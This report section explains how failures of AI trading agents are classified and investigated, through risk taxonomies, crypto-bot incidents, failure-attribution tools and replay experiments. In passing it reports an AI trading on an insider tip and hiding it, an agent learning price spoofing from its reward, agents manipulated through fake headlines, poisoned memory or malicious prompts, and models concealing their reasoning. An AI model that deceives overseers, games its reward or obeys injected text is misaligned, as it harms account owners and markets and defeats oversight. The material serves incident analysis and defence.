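The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) presents the worry as specific to autonomous agents rather than the algorithms that have traded for years. A sceptic could reply that language models add little to an old problem. Ross and colleagues note that similar algorithms amplified the 2010 crash, and the worst collapses in Wang and Saxena's simulation came from stop-losses, which any rule-based program can use. Language-model agents are also slow, and one that takes four minutes to decide cannot compete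 on speed with trading programs that react in a fraction of a second.

The sceptic is right that the feedback loop is old and doesn't depend on the kind of software placing the orders. But language models let a single piece of text affect trading in more accounts. A traditional stop-loss can't react to a rumour, and a momentum program and a value program usually trade on different signals. In the simulation, a fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, even after the researchers gave them five different investing styles. Customers who chose those styles would probably think their accounts had little in common.

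## How these failures are classified

When an agent loses money or breaks a rule, its owner, the broker or a regulator has to work out what kind of failure occurred, because the remedy depends on it. Suppose the example agent loses half its account. If the order tool misplaced a decimal point, an engineer needs to fix the tool. If a thief had the API key, the customer needs a new key. But if the agent used all the leverage its permissions allowed, neither repair would stop it from using that much again.

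Classification also helps people compare incidents and decide who must act. A customer can lower one agent's leverage limit, for example, but can't stop thousands of other agents from selling at the same moment.

Existing schemes sort failures by cause, by stage of the trading process, by type of risk or by harm, so one event can have several correct labels. When an agent sells at a loss after reading a fake headline, the cause is a manipulated input, the failure begins at the data stage, and the harm is financial.

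### Types of risk and stages of trading

The November 2026 survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* presents Finance Agent Oversight (FinAO), a scheme that sorts risks into five types. The type determines which part of a firm must act on a finding. The last column below applies the types to trading agents.

| Type of risk | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Is the agent's apparent skill real? | An agent does well in tests on years that its model already knows about |
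| Strategy | Does the agent take sensible risks? | An agent keeps leverage at 5 in a volatile market |
| Operational and cyber | Did a system fail, or did someone attack it? | A provider updates the model without warning |
| Conduct and compliance | Can the firm show why the agent made each trade? | GPT-4 trades on an insider tip and hides it |
| Systemic and market integrity | Do agents herd, collude or fail together? | Hundreds of agents sell on one headline |

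Model risk and strategy risk are easy to confuse because both can lead to disappointing returns. The survey cites one test in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% when the test period began after the model's training data ended. Much of their apparent skill had probably come from training data that included the outcomes, which is a model risk. In another test, models that followed every rule still suffered large drawdowns under stress, which is a strategy risk. Better test data would help expose the first problem but wouldn't make the trading in the second test safer.

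FinAO also divides the trading process into six stages:

- data and information
- research and signal generation
- books and records, meaning what the agent believes about its holdings and the market
- orders and execution
- performance and risk attribution, which asks whether profits are real and where they came from
- market conduct and stability.

The survey follows a hypothetical failure through several of these stages. On day 1, an agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. By day 5, it has relied on that belief to buy 3,000 shares in two purchases. A review begins on day 9, after a loss. The orders caused the loss, but the failure began with the altered data and persisted in the agent's records. Blocking the source of the headline would not be enough, because the agent could act on the stored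 belief again.

The risk types are less helpful for choosing a remedy, because one type can cover several causes. A stolen key, a server outage and an unannounced model update are all operational or cyber risks, but each needs a different fix. The survey also leaves out order limits and kill switches, since it is about the evidence reviewers need. FinAO is designed to sort research on oversight, so a firm that uses it for incidents has to adapt it.

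### Missing safeguards and routes of attack

Wang and Saxena developed their scheme, FARSIGHT, to assess an agent's design, so a firm can use it before anything goes wrong. Four of its categories concern robustness in a market crisis and three concern security.

| Category | What the assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Foresight | A way to notice signs of a coming crash |
| Reaction | A way to halt trading without waiting for the model |
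| Loss containment | Stop-losses, caps on exposure and pauses in trading |
| Recovery | A way to adapt and return to stable operation |
| Attacks on information | Checks on the source of news and on whether other sources confirm it |
| Attacks on the agent | Protection of its prompts, tools and memory |
| Agent as attacker | Ways to isolate a compromised agent before it harms others |

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs. Twelve received no credit in at least one robustness category, and none received full credit for reaction or for protection against attacks on information. Wang and Saxena estimate that an agent trading daily needs to react to a shock within about 10 seconds, and a high-frequency trader within 0.1 milliseconds. The TradingAgents design takes more than four minutes to make a decision, which is too slow for either.

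The ratings depend on who makes them and what they examine. A language model that assessed the same designs disagreed with the human experts on 53% of judgements. For the seven designs with public code, ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases.

FARSIGHT has no suitable category for an agent that breaks the law without anyone attacking it. Byrd's agent learned spoofing from its reward, and GPT-4 traded on a genuine tip. The agent-as-attacker category excludes both because it covers only agents that an outsider has already compromised.

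In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a broader taxonomy of failures in agentic systems. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. It covers mistakes made without an attacker, such as misinterpreting an instruction, as well as attacks, such as planting false entries in an agent's memory. But because it applies to agents of every kind, it has no separate categories for excessive leverage, price manipulation or market crashes.

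Crashes are classified separately. According to Wang and Saxena, Ng divides AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error-cascade and disinformation crashes. A crash can fit more than one category. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline started one crash and hundreds of similar sales deepened it, so it fits both the disinformation and herding labels. The disinformation label suggests a source check as a remedy, while the herding label suggests an automatic halt.

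### Sorting by harm

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls actual harm an AI incident and potential harm an AI hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count, including injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain legal rights, and harm to property. Breaches of securities law are not on the list, so an illegal trade would usually count as an incident because of the losses it causes.

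The OECD's incident monitor applies these labels to news stories, with AI-generated explanations that do not represent the organisation's official views. Its entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* labels the Bank's warning about agents acting alike a hazard, because no harm has occurred. A rise in recorded hazards could therefore partly reflect more warnings rather than more danger.

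This distinction is useful soon after an event, because a loss is often obvious long before anyone knows its cause. But it is little help in finding a remedy. For example, the monitor labels both Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer and a theft from another crypto bot, AiXBT, as incidents.

Definitions also differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that caused or could have caused harm, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

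The two definitions can classify the same event differently, as the example agent shows. Suppose it buys $50,000 of an asset with its $10,000, and the price falls 10%. The agent's own money is now $5,000, or 11.1% of its $45,000 position, just above the 10% at which the broker would liquidate it. The price then recovers, and the agent sells at a small profit. This is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under the other definition. The agent needs a lower leverage limit whichever definition is used, but a regulator that collected only incidents as the OECD defines them would not learn of the event.

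A single label is also too crude for detailed comparisons. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Even with better descriptions, comparisons depend on which events people report. Public databases of AI incidents have omitted algorithmic-trading failures that newspapers and regulators had already described, so the databases are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

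### Five questions in order

None of these schemes leads directly from a loss to its cause, but a series of questions can narrow it down.

| Question | What a problem here would mean | Usual remedy | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the software match its specification? | If not, a software defect | Fix and retest the software | Engineers |
| 2. Were the credentials or inputs compromised? | A break-in or a manipulated input | Replace the credentials or check the sources | Security staff |
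| 3. Did the objective omit something? | Objective misspecification | Change the reward or instruction, or add a hard limit | Whoever set the objective |
| 4. Did behaviour or the market change? | Drift, or a setting that no longer fits | Restore the target or reduce the position | Whoever monitors the agent |
| 5. Was the harm visible only across many agents? | Herding or collusion | Coordinated halts, or changes to market rules | Exchanges and regulators |

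The first question covers faults in writing software and in installing it, such as the faulty deployment behind Knight Capital's losses in 2012. This question and the one about credentials and inputs come before the others because their answers can make the others irrelevant. If someone placed the order with stolen credentials, for instance, the agent's objective doesn't explain it.

Question 3 covers excessive risk, but also an agent that learns to manipulate prices because its reward counts only profit, since that objective is misspecified too. For question 4, the investigator needs to compare the agent's behaviour and the market with how they were when someone chose the settings, because a change in either can make a once-suitable setting too risky.

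Question 5 requires records from many accounts. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the 2010 flash crash as an example of how automated systems can each behave as designed and still destabilise the market together. It cites Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that intermediaries did not change their behaviour as prices fell. A broker that examined only one of these traders might have found nothing unusual.

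A failure can have several causes, so an investigator shouldn't stop at the first problem. For each problem, it helps to ask whether the loss would still have happened without it. If the agents in a crash were all responding to a fake headline, questions 2 and 5 both reveal a problem, and fixing either could prevent much of the damage.

Some cases also can't be classified with these questions. GPT-4's insider trade is one, because the software worked, the tip was genuine and the agent had been told the rule it broke. A loss may also involve no failure, since a sensible trade within the agent's mandate can still lose money.

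### AiXBT: the agent or its control panel?

On 18 March 2025, AiXBT, an automated commentator on crypto markets, sent an attacker about 55 ether (roughly $100,000). The money came from what the project called a simulation wallet, which AiXBT used to build model portfolios.

Early accounts of the aixbt loss conflicted. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the bot said it "got baited into sending" the money. A person affiliated with the project, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent and said a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported this explanation but also suggested that the attacker had coaxed the bot through social media posts. It noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account.

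The attacker probably got in through the dashboard. The project's staff could inspect it, whereas the bot's posts were unreliable, and one of them gave the loss as only 30 ether. The team also paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which fits a break-in. However, this explanation depends heavily on rxbt's account, and rxbt had a reason to protect the agent's reputation. The AI Incident Database's *AIXBT autonomous AI crypto bot* describes the same sequence but repeatedly qualifies it with "allegedly".

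The two explanations also overlap, because someone who had broken into the dashboard still needed the agent to act on the queued messages. Question 2 therefore reveals a problem in both cases, but the remedy differs. Better access control would protect the dashboard, but it wouldn't stop a stranger from persuading the agent through public posts. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both the unauthorised access and the malicious prompts, but the incident label doesn't depend on which was essential.

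### Lobstar Wilde: several causes

The bot Lobstar Wilde lost its holdings in February 2026 without being hacked. Its developer, Nik Pash, published the fullest account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. He had given the bot a wallet containing $50,000, access to trading protocols and a Twitter account. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who asked for money.

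The failure began when the bot tried to use a tool whose name exceeded its model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected the whole conversation, and Pash had to start a new one. The bot's software normally prompts the model to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but it had no such step before a crash. The bot kept the files containing its personality and long-term notes but lost its knowledge of the 52 million tokens.

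Pash told the bot to read its old conversations. These showed that it had been sending tokens, but not how many it owned. A stranger then asked for 4 units of the cryptocurrency solana, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's infection. The bot bought about $300 of its own tokens and only then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all to the stranger.

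Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000, which Finder attributes to the bot, to Pash's figure of roughly $450,000. The estimates may differ partly because selling so many tokens would have lowered their price.

ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, also reports a competing explanation, that the bot intended to send about 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283. A user of X suggested that it had misread the decimal places. Pash's version is more convincing, because an error of three decimal places would match the bot's entire balance only by coincidence. But his post doesn't reproduce the transfer request, which would be the best way to check.

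If Pash is right, the loss had at least four causes:

- A software fault ended the conversation.
- The bot had never saved its token balance to a file.
- It didn't check its balance before the purchase.
- No hard limit stopped a transfer of the whole wallet.

Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss. Pash blames the 200-character limit at one point, but fixing that alone would leave the bot exposed to any other crash that erased the conversation. The explanation in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) is even less useful. It attributes the loss to a misread request, but on Pash's account, the bot understood the request and was wrong about its own wallet, so clearer wording from the stranger would not have helped.

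FinAO's books-and-records stage describes this error well. Trading firms compare their records with the broker's every day, and a similar check against the blockchain could have revealed that the bot already held most of the tokens. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that tested this kind of reconciliation with deliberately introduced faults. FARSIGHT fits less well because its memory category assumes an attacker and its robustness categories concern market crises, although a cap on losses would have helped here too.

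### The three cases compared

The example agent's loss, which followed an 11.1% fall in the price over a week, is simpler to classify. The software and credentials worked, but the instruction to avoid large losses was too vague. The answer to question 4 depends on the asset. If its price normally moves about 4% a day, a typical week's move is about 10.6% (4% × √7), so the fall was not unusual. If it normally moves 1% a day, the fall was more than four times a typical week's move, and the market had probably changed as well.

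| Question | AiXBT | Lobstar Wilde | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software | No defect reported | A fault ended the conversation | Worked as specified |
| 2. Credentials or inputs | Dashboard probably compromised | Not compromised, according to Pash | Not compromised |
| 3. Objective | No effective limit on the transfer | No effective limit on the transfer | No definition of a large loss |
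| 4. Change | None reported | Lost its knowledge of the balance | Depends on the asset's normal volatility |
| 5. Many agents | No | No | Requires records from other accounts |

A daily cap on transfers would have reduced the two crypto bots' losses, and a lower leverage limit would have reduced the example agent's. An owner can set hard limits like these without knowing which failure will come first. But the cap alone would not have removed the intruder from AiXBT's dashboard or corrected Lobstar Wilde's error about its wallet.

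## How investigators reconstruct an agent's decisions

Outsiders could see the transfers from AiXBT's and Lobstar Wilde's wallets, but they had to rely on people connected with the bots to learn why the bots made them. An investigator with the full records can test those people's explanations. Investigators usually stop the trading first, then preserve the evidence, build a timeline, list rival explanations, test them and report what remains uncertain.

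In an invented case, the example agent again has $10,000 and permission to use up to 5 times leverage. On day 1, its owner adds "Never use more than 2 times leverage" to its instruction, but nobody adds this limit to the order software. On day 22, the agent reads favourable news and buys $50,000 of an asset. By day 29, the price has fallen 11.1%, the broker has liquidated the position, and about $4,400 remains. The owner wants to know why the agent exceeded the limit.

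### Stopping the agent without losing evidence

To stop a trading agent, someone has to withdraw its permission to trade and cancel its pending orders. Open positions need a separate decision, because a leveraged position can keep losing money after the agent stops, while selling a large one at once can push the price down. *AIR* (2026), which tests an incident-response system for AI agents, scores containment and recovery separately from writing a rule to prevent a repeat of the incident. It gives no recovery score when the harm is irreversible, as it is for most completed trades.

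The investigator should copy the agent's memory, prompts and settings before anyone restarts it. A restart can erase the conversation, which is how the agent Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens. The investigator should also question a copy of the agent instead of using its running conversation, because each question adds text to the history that the investigator may later want to replay.

Some records belong to the company that provides the model and may not last long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which the provider kept nothing. With a 30-day period, the prompts from day 1 of the invented case would be deleted two days after the liquidation. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for agents that help with financial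 decisions.

### What each record can prove

No single record explains a trade. Legal duties cover some of the records below but not necessarily an agent's prompts or memory.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange and broker order records | What the account ordered and traded, and when | Why |
| Clock synchronisation logs | The true order of events on different machines | Whether one event caused another |
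| Permissions and login records | Which credential placed the order and what it allowed | Whether a thief was using it |
| Model and prompt versions | Which configuration the firm had chosen | Whether the provider changed the model under the same name |
| Inputs | Which prices and news reached the model | Which of them mattered |
| Memory history | When a note appeared and which prompts included it | Whether it changed a decision |
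| Tool calls | What the model requested and what the software did | Why the model requested it |
| Configuration changes | Who changed an instruction or limit, and when | What effect the change had |
| Staff messages | What people knew, approved or overrode | Whether their descriptions were accurate |

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks evidence about trading agents as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

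1. the agent's own account, including its stated reasoning and confidence
2. internal records, such as order, tool-call and memory logs
3. running the agent again, on the same inputs or under stress
4. inspection of the model's internal workings
5. confirmation from an exchange, broker or blockchain.

A log that the agent can rewrite belongs at the first level, however detailed it is. In the survey's fictional Nvidia example, the agent's memory shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement, which is the record to trust, shows 2,800 because the last order was only partly filled.

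The ranking measures how independent the evidence is, not how useful it is for a particular question. A broker's statement is excellent proof that the account bought $50,000 of an asset, but only lower-ranked evidence can help explain why.

The survey also lists five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The studies it reviewed recorded at most three of the five. They mostly covered research systems, and a regulated firm may keep more records.

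### Building the timeline

Records from different machines often disagree about the time. In the invented case, the investigator finds the following:

| Source | Event | Recorded time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration history | Owner adds the 2 times limit | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Memory history | Agent writes "Small positions wasted the last rally" | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Memory history | Agent writes "Strong trends deserve full size" | Day 15 | Day 15 |
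| News service | Favourable headline appears | Day 22, 14:30:20 | 14:30:20 |
| Agent's server | Prompt includes the limit, both notes and the headline | Day 22, 14:29:50 | 14:30:50 |
| Agent's server | Model requests a $50,000 purchase | Day 22, 14:30:04 | 14:31:04 |
| Broker | Order arrives | Day 22, 14:31:05 | 14:31:05 |

The agent read the headline after it was published, but the server's clock was about a minute slow, so the log puts the reading 30 seconds before publication. That could look like inside information. Investigators can detect the clock error because the order number links the model's request to the broker's record. The two recorded times are about a minute apart, and an order normally takes less than a second to arrive.

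The timeline also rules out some explanations. The matching order number shows that the agent's own software placed the order, not a thief using a copied key. The model's output specified $50,000, so the order tool didn't misplace a decimal point. The limit was in the prompt, so nobody had forgotten to include it.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Investigators can then read the agent's reasoning or ask it why it bought so much. Reasoning written before the order may have influenced it, because the model bases its later output on what it has already written. If the agent explains the order only afterwards, that explanation can't have caused the order and may misreport what did.

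Shkolnikov tested this with a guessing game. He told two models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because they had made no choice until he asked. When he put a secret choice in the prompt beforehand, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. Once a choice was in the conversation, the models also produced explanations to fit it. They could report a reason reliably if the prompt had supplied one. An agent's later explanation therefore deserves more trust if an earlier record contains the same reason.

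The reasoning an agent writes as it makes a decision can also be misleading. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a 2025 study by AlMarri and colleagues in which models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, but their explanations did not match the inputs that had driven their answers. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest in which six leading models traded crypto with real money, one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. The survey adds that training a trading model on profit also shapes the reasoning it writes.

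Written reasoning is still worth reading, because it can reveal what to test. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI models wrote about cheating on tests before they cheated. But when the researchers penalised such reasoning in training, the models could learn to hide it. The survey gives no figure for how often a trading agent's stated reason is the real one, so an investigator can't discount it by a known error rate.

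Suppose the example agent wrote "strong trend, taking full size" before it bought. The wording echoes the second note in its memory, which makes memory a plausible cause of the purchase, but it could also be a conventional justification for a decision that the news had prompted.

### Listing rival explanations

To generate explanations, investigators can use a framework that Ezell and colleagues adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It has three groups of factors. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Both can lead to the third group, cognitive errors, which are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to sort visible behaviour and don't assume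 that the agent thinks like a person.

| Group | Possible explanation in the invented case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The provider changed the model | Compare the old and new versions |
| Context | The news was too persuasive | Remove the news |
| Context | The stored notes conflicted with the limit | Remove the notes |
| Cognitive, observation | The agent overlooked the limit | Move the limit next to the order request |
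| Cognitive, understanding | The agent miscalculated its leverage | Supply the correct figure |

The framework's main strength is that it links each kind of cause to the records needed to examine it. It also discourages an investigator from stopping at "the model made a bad decision", because that decision may have an earlier cause that someone can fix. But Ezell and colleagues do not measure whether using it helps investigators find causes more reliably. Their case study, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ends with a list of missing records because the public information could not establish why the agent had obeyed a malicious email. They also leave out causes specific to one field, so a trading investigator must add price impact, leverage and the behaviour of other agents.

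Counting what failures have in common can suggest a cause, but it can mislead when the shared feature is just as common across all cases. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines attacks that made agents act unsafely. The harmful text had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used this route. Similarly, if an agent reads news before nearly every trade, it will have read news before nearly every losing trade, whether or not the news contributed to the loss.

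### Can software find the failing step?

A long-running agent may produce thousands of pages of logs, so investigators would like software to find the step where things went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested methods for doing this on failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but no method found the exact step in more than 14.2%.

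Results have improved since then. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the steps that each decision depended on. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how information passes from one step to the next, then uses a language model to identify the error that started the failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler program that ranks steps by their words and characters. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on a new collection of 220 failures with complete inputs, and lets one method rerun the agents from suspicious steps.

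| Method | Failures in the test | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | Natural | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Natural, shorter logs | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Natural, longer logs | 29.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Natural, both lengths | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Natural, new collection | 33.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural, new collection | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Deliberately inserted | 80.3% |
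| Duan and colleagues | Deliberately inserted | 90.9% |

The two highest figures come from a benchmark called Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer certain, but the inserted errors seem unusually easy to find. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of them after the researchers hid the meaningful words, so it was probably relying on superficial patterns. On kinds of agent it had not trained on, the program found 49.0% of the errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% found by always choosing the last step.

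Natural failures better indicate how these methods would perform in a real investigation, and the best methods still miss about half of the failing steps in them. Larger models don't consistently do better, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Chen and colleagues' 33.3% accuracy also depends on giving the method the correct answer to the agent's task. Without that answer, accuracy was 27.6%, and few trades have a correct answer to give.

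People also disagree about which step to blame. Before discussing their labels, the experts in Chen and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers define the step differently, too. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. Chen and colleagues move the blame to a later checker if its job was to catch the error. If a risk-checking agent had approved the $50,000 purchase, investigators would blame the purchase request under the first definition and the approval under the second.

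The contents of a log can matter more than the software used to analyse it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) inserted faults into simulated workflows and asked five leading models to find them. With full logs, the models found the origin of the failure in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields covered by two common logging standards, they still detected nearly every failure but located at most 0.5% of the origins. Some logs fitted two origins equally well, so the correct answer was that the origin couldn't be determined from the evidence. Even when prompted to check for this, two of the five models named a single origin every time.

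These tools are therefore better suited to shortlisting steps than to identifying the right one. In one test on natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step first 37.5% of the time and in its top three 77.8% of the time.

### Testing a cause by replay

In a replay, the investigator restores the agent to the moment before a decision, connects it to a dummy order tool and lets it decide again. A language model can answer differently each time, so the investigator repeats this many times and counts the results, then changes one thing and does the same again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to its history without such a test.

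These are the invented results for the example agent, with 100 replays of each version:

| Version | Replays that exceed the limit | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| News removed | 58 | 48% to 68% |
| Memory removed | 10 | 4% to 16% |
| Hard limit added | 0 | See below |

For a share *p* of *n* replays, the range is about

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The rate was 2 percentage points lower without the news, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The news may have had no effect, or a moderate effect too small to detect with 100 replays. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 replays of each version.

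Removing the memory lowered the rate by 50 points, with a margin of about 11, which is strong evidence that the stored notes made the agent more likely to exceed the limit. You can also estimate how likely it is that the purchase on day 22 depended on them. The agent exceeded the limit in 60 replays with the notes and in 10 without them. At most 10 of the 60 would have happened anyway, so at least 50, or five in six, depended on the notes. The 10 replays that exceeded the limit without the notes also show that the written limit was unreliable even in their absence.

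The hard limit rejects any order above 2 times leverage. In general, a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but engineers can check the limit's code instead of relying on the count.

Showing that the hard limit would have stopped the large purchase doesn't explain why the agent requested it. With the limit in place, none of those 100 replays would end in the purchase, whether the request came from the notes, the news or chance. The agent might still have requested it about 60 times and had it rejected each time. The memory test changes what the agent reads, so it can show what led to the request. The owner may need both findings, because deleting the notes removes a cause, while the limit protects against causes that nobody has found.

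Some methods, such as *CausalFlow* (2026), use a looser test and count a step as responsible if at least one of several replacement steps turns failure into success. The example agent stays within its limit in 40% of replays even when nothing is changed, so three irrelevant replacements would produce at least one apparent success 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares how often each outcome occurs, which is safer for an agent that behaves randomly.

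Removing the memory also shortens the prompt and may delete useful facts, so the investigator should run another version with neutral notes of the same length. He could also keep the original notes but label them as the owner's, because the apparent source of a statement can affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented models with the same false claim, either as their own thought or as text from elsewhere. The rate at which the models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points between the two presentations.

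### Why a replay may differ from the original

An agent can make different decisions from identical inputs. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Khatchadourian (2026) reran agents on financial tasks more than 4,700 times. The leading models were consistent in 50% to 96% of cases. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent, but only 20% to 42% accurate. A single replay that stays within the limit therefore proves very little.

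The saved state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task, restored them and compared what happened next with the original run. The task's tools failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the restored environment. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original. When they failed 20% of the time, 20 differed. Five copies of each restored state always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The runs differed because the snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every run matched. The final outcome was the same in all versions, so the error might not have changed an investigator's conclusion. However, a trading agent could act differently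 after a failed price request.

Hosted models are harder to investigate because the provider can update a model without notice or withdraw it. The investigator can then test only a substitute, whose behaviour may differ. A newer substitute's training data may also cover the price fall after day 22, which could make it more cautious than the original was. The survey describes research in which models recalled exact market returns from before their training cutoff, even when told not to. Keeping a copy of the original model avoids these problems, but customers of a hosted service usually can't do so.

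### Markets that would have reacted differently

A replay of the decision on day 22 can use the recorded prices, because everything the agent read came before its order. Working out what would have happened after a different decision is harder, but for one small account the recorded prices are a reasonable guide. At 2 times leverage, the agent would have held $20,000 of the asset and lost about $2,200 by day 29 instead of about $5,600. The excess leverage cost about $3,300 up to that point. But the broker would not have liquidated the smaller position, so the final difference depends on when the agent would have sold.

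When many agents trade, their actions partly determine the recorded prices. In the earlier example of a falling share price, sales by 100 agents lowered the price by $1 and led 50 more agents to sell. If an investigator removed the first 100 agents' sales but replayed the other agents on the recorded prices, the price would still drop by $1 and the 50 agents would still sell, so the first sales would appear to have made no difference. To avoid this error, the investigator needs a simulated market in which prices respond to orders, and the result then depends on that market's assumptions.

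A similar problem can occur within one account. If the notes had led to purchases before day 22, removing the notes just before the final decision would leave those purchases in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such a test measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect, the investigator would have to start the replay before the agent wrote the first note and simulate the following two weeks.

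### When either cause would have been enough

The example agent had two notes encouraging large positions. In further invented replays, removing only the first note leaves 59 breaches in 100, removing only the second leaves 57, and removing both leaves 10. Either note was therefore enough to produce nearly the whole effect, so testing them separately makes neither seem to matter.

*Causal Agent Replay* handles such combinations with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each note's share is the average of what it adds with and without the other. The first adds 47 points alone (57 − 10) and 1 point alongside the second (60 − 59), averaging 24. The second adds 49 and 3, averaging 26. The shares add up to the full 50 points, but a reader could wrongly conclude that deleting one note would halve the problem, when it would barely help. An investigator should therefore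 report the result for every combination as well as the shares. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method's author has tested it only on two artificial examples.

### Reporting the findings

A good report separates findings by the evidence behind them. In the invented case, the records establish that the model requested $50,000 while the 2 times limit was in its prompt. The replays strongly support the claim that the notes led to the request, provided that the replays used the original model and neutral notes didn't have the same effect. The role of the news is unresolved. The report should give the number of replays and list any records that are missing, so that others can judge how much their absence might change the result.

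The owner may not want to publish the full logs, which can contain private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the complete one if they ask.

Once investigators find the cause, they can also look for other decisions it affected. In the survey's Nvidia example, the reviewer finds two purchases that relied on the false belief and clears an unrelated bond trade. The search should include profitable trades, because a manipulated agent does not always lose money. In an experiment by Na and colleagues (2026), described in the survey, attackers manipulated teams of trading agents, and the median loss from a successful attack was zero. The example agent wrote its first note two weeks before the large purchase and its second a week before, and either note may have pushed other, profitable trades over the limit.

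## What past trading investigations found

The invented case involved one small account whose records were nearly complete. Regulators investigating real failures have to combine data from thousands of traders, or piece together what happened inside a firm from its code, e-mails and staff. The best-documented cases predate language-model agents. The closest precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because the program at its centre had permission to trade and followed its user's settings.

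### The sell program in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded for almost $100,000. Ordinary orders had disappeared from some order books, so market orders traded against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use.

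The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after it. Their staff had noticed one firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., and whose trades made up about 9% of the volume in E-mini futures, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The regulators accepted that the firm was hedging, or protecting itself against a further fall in shares it already owned. They did not name the firm, but journalists soon identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

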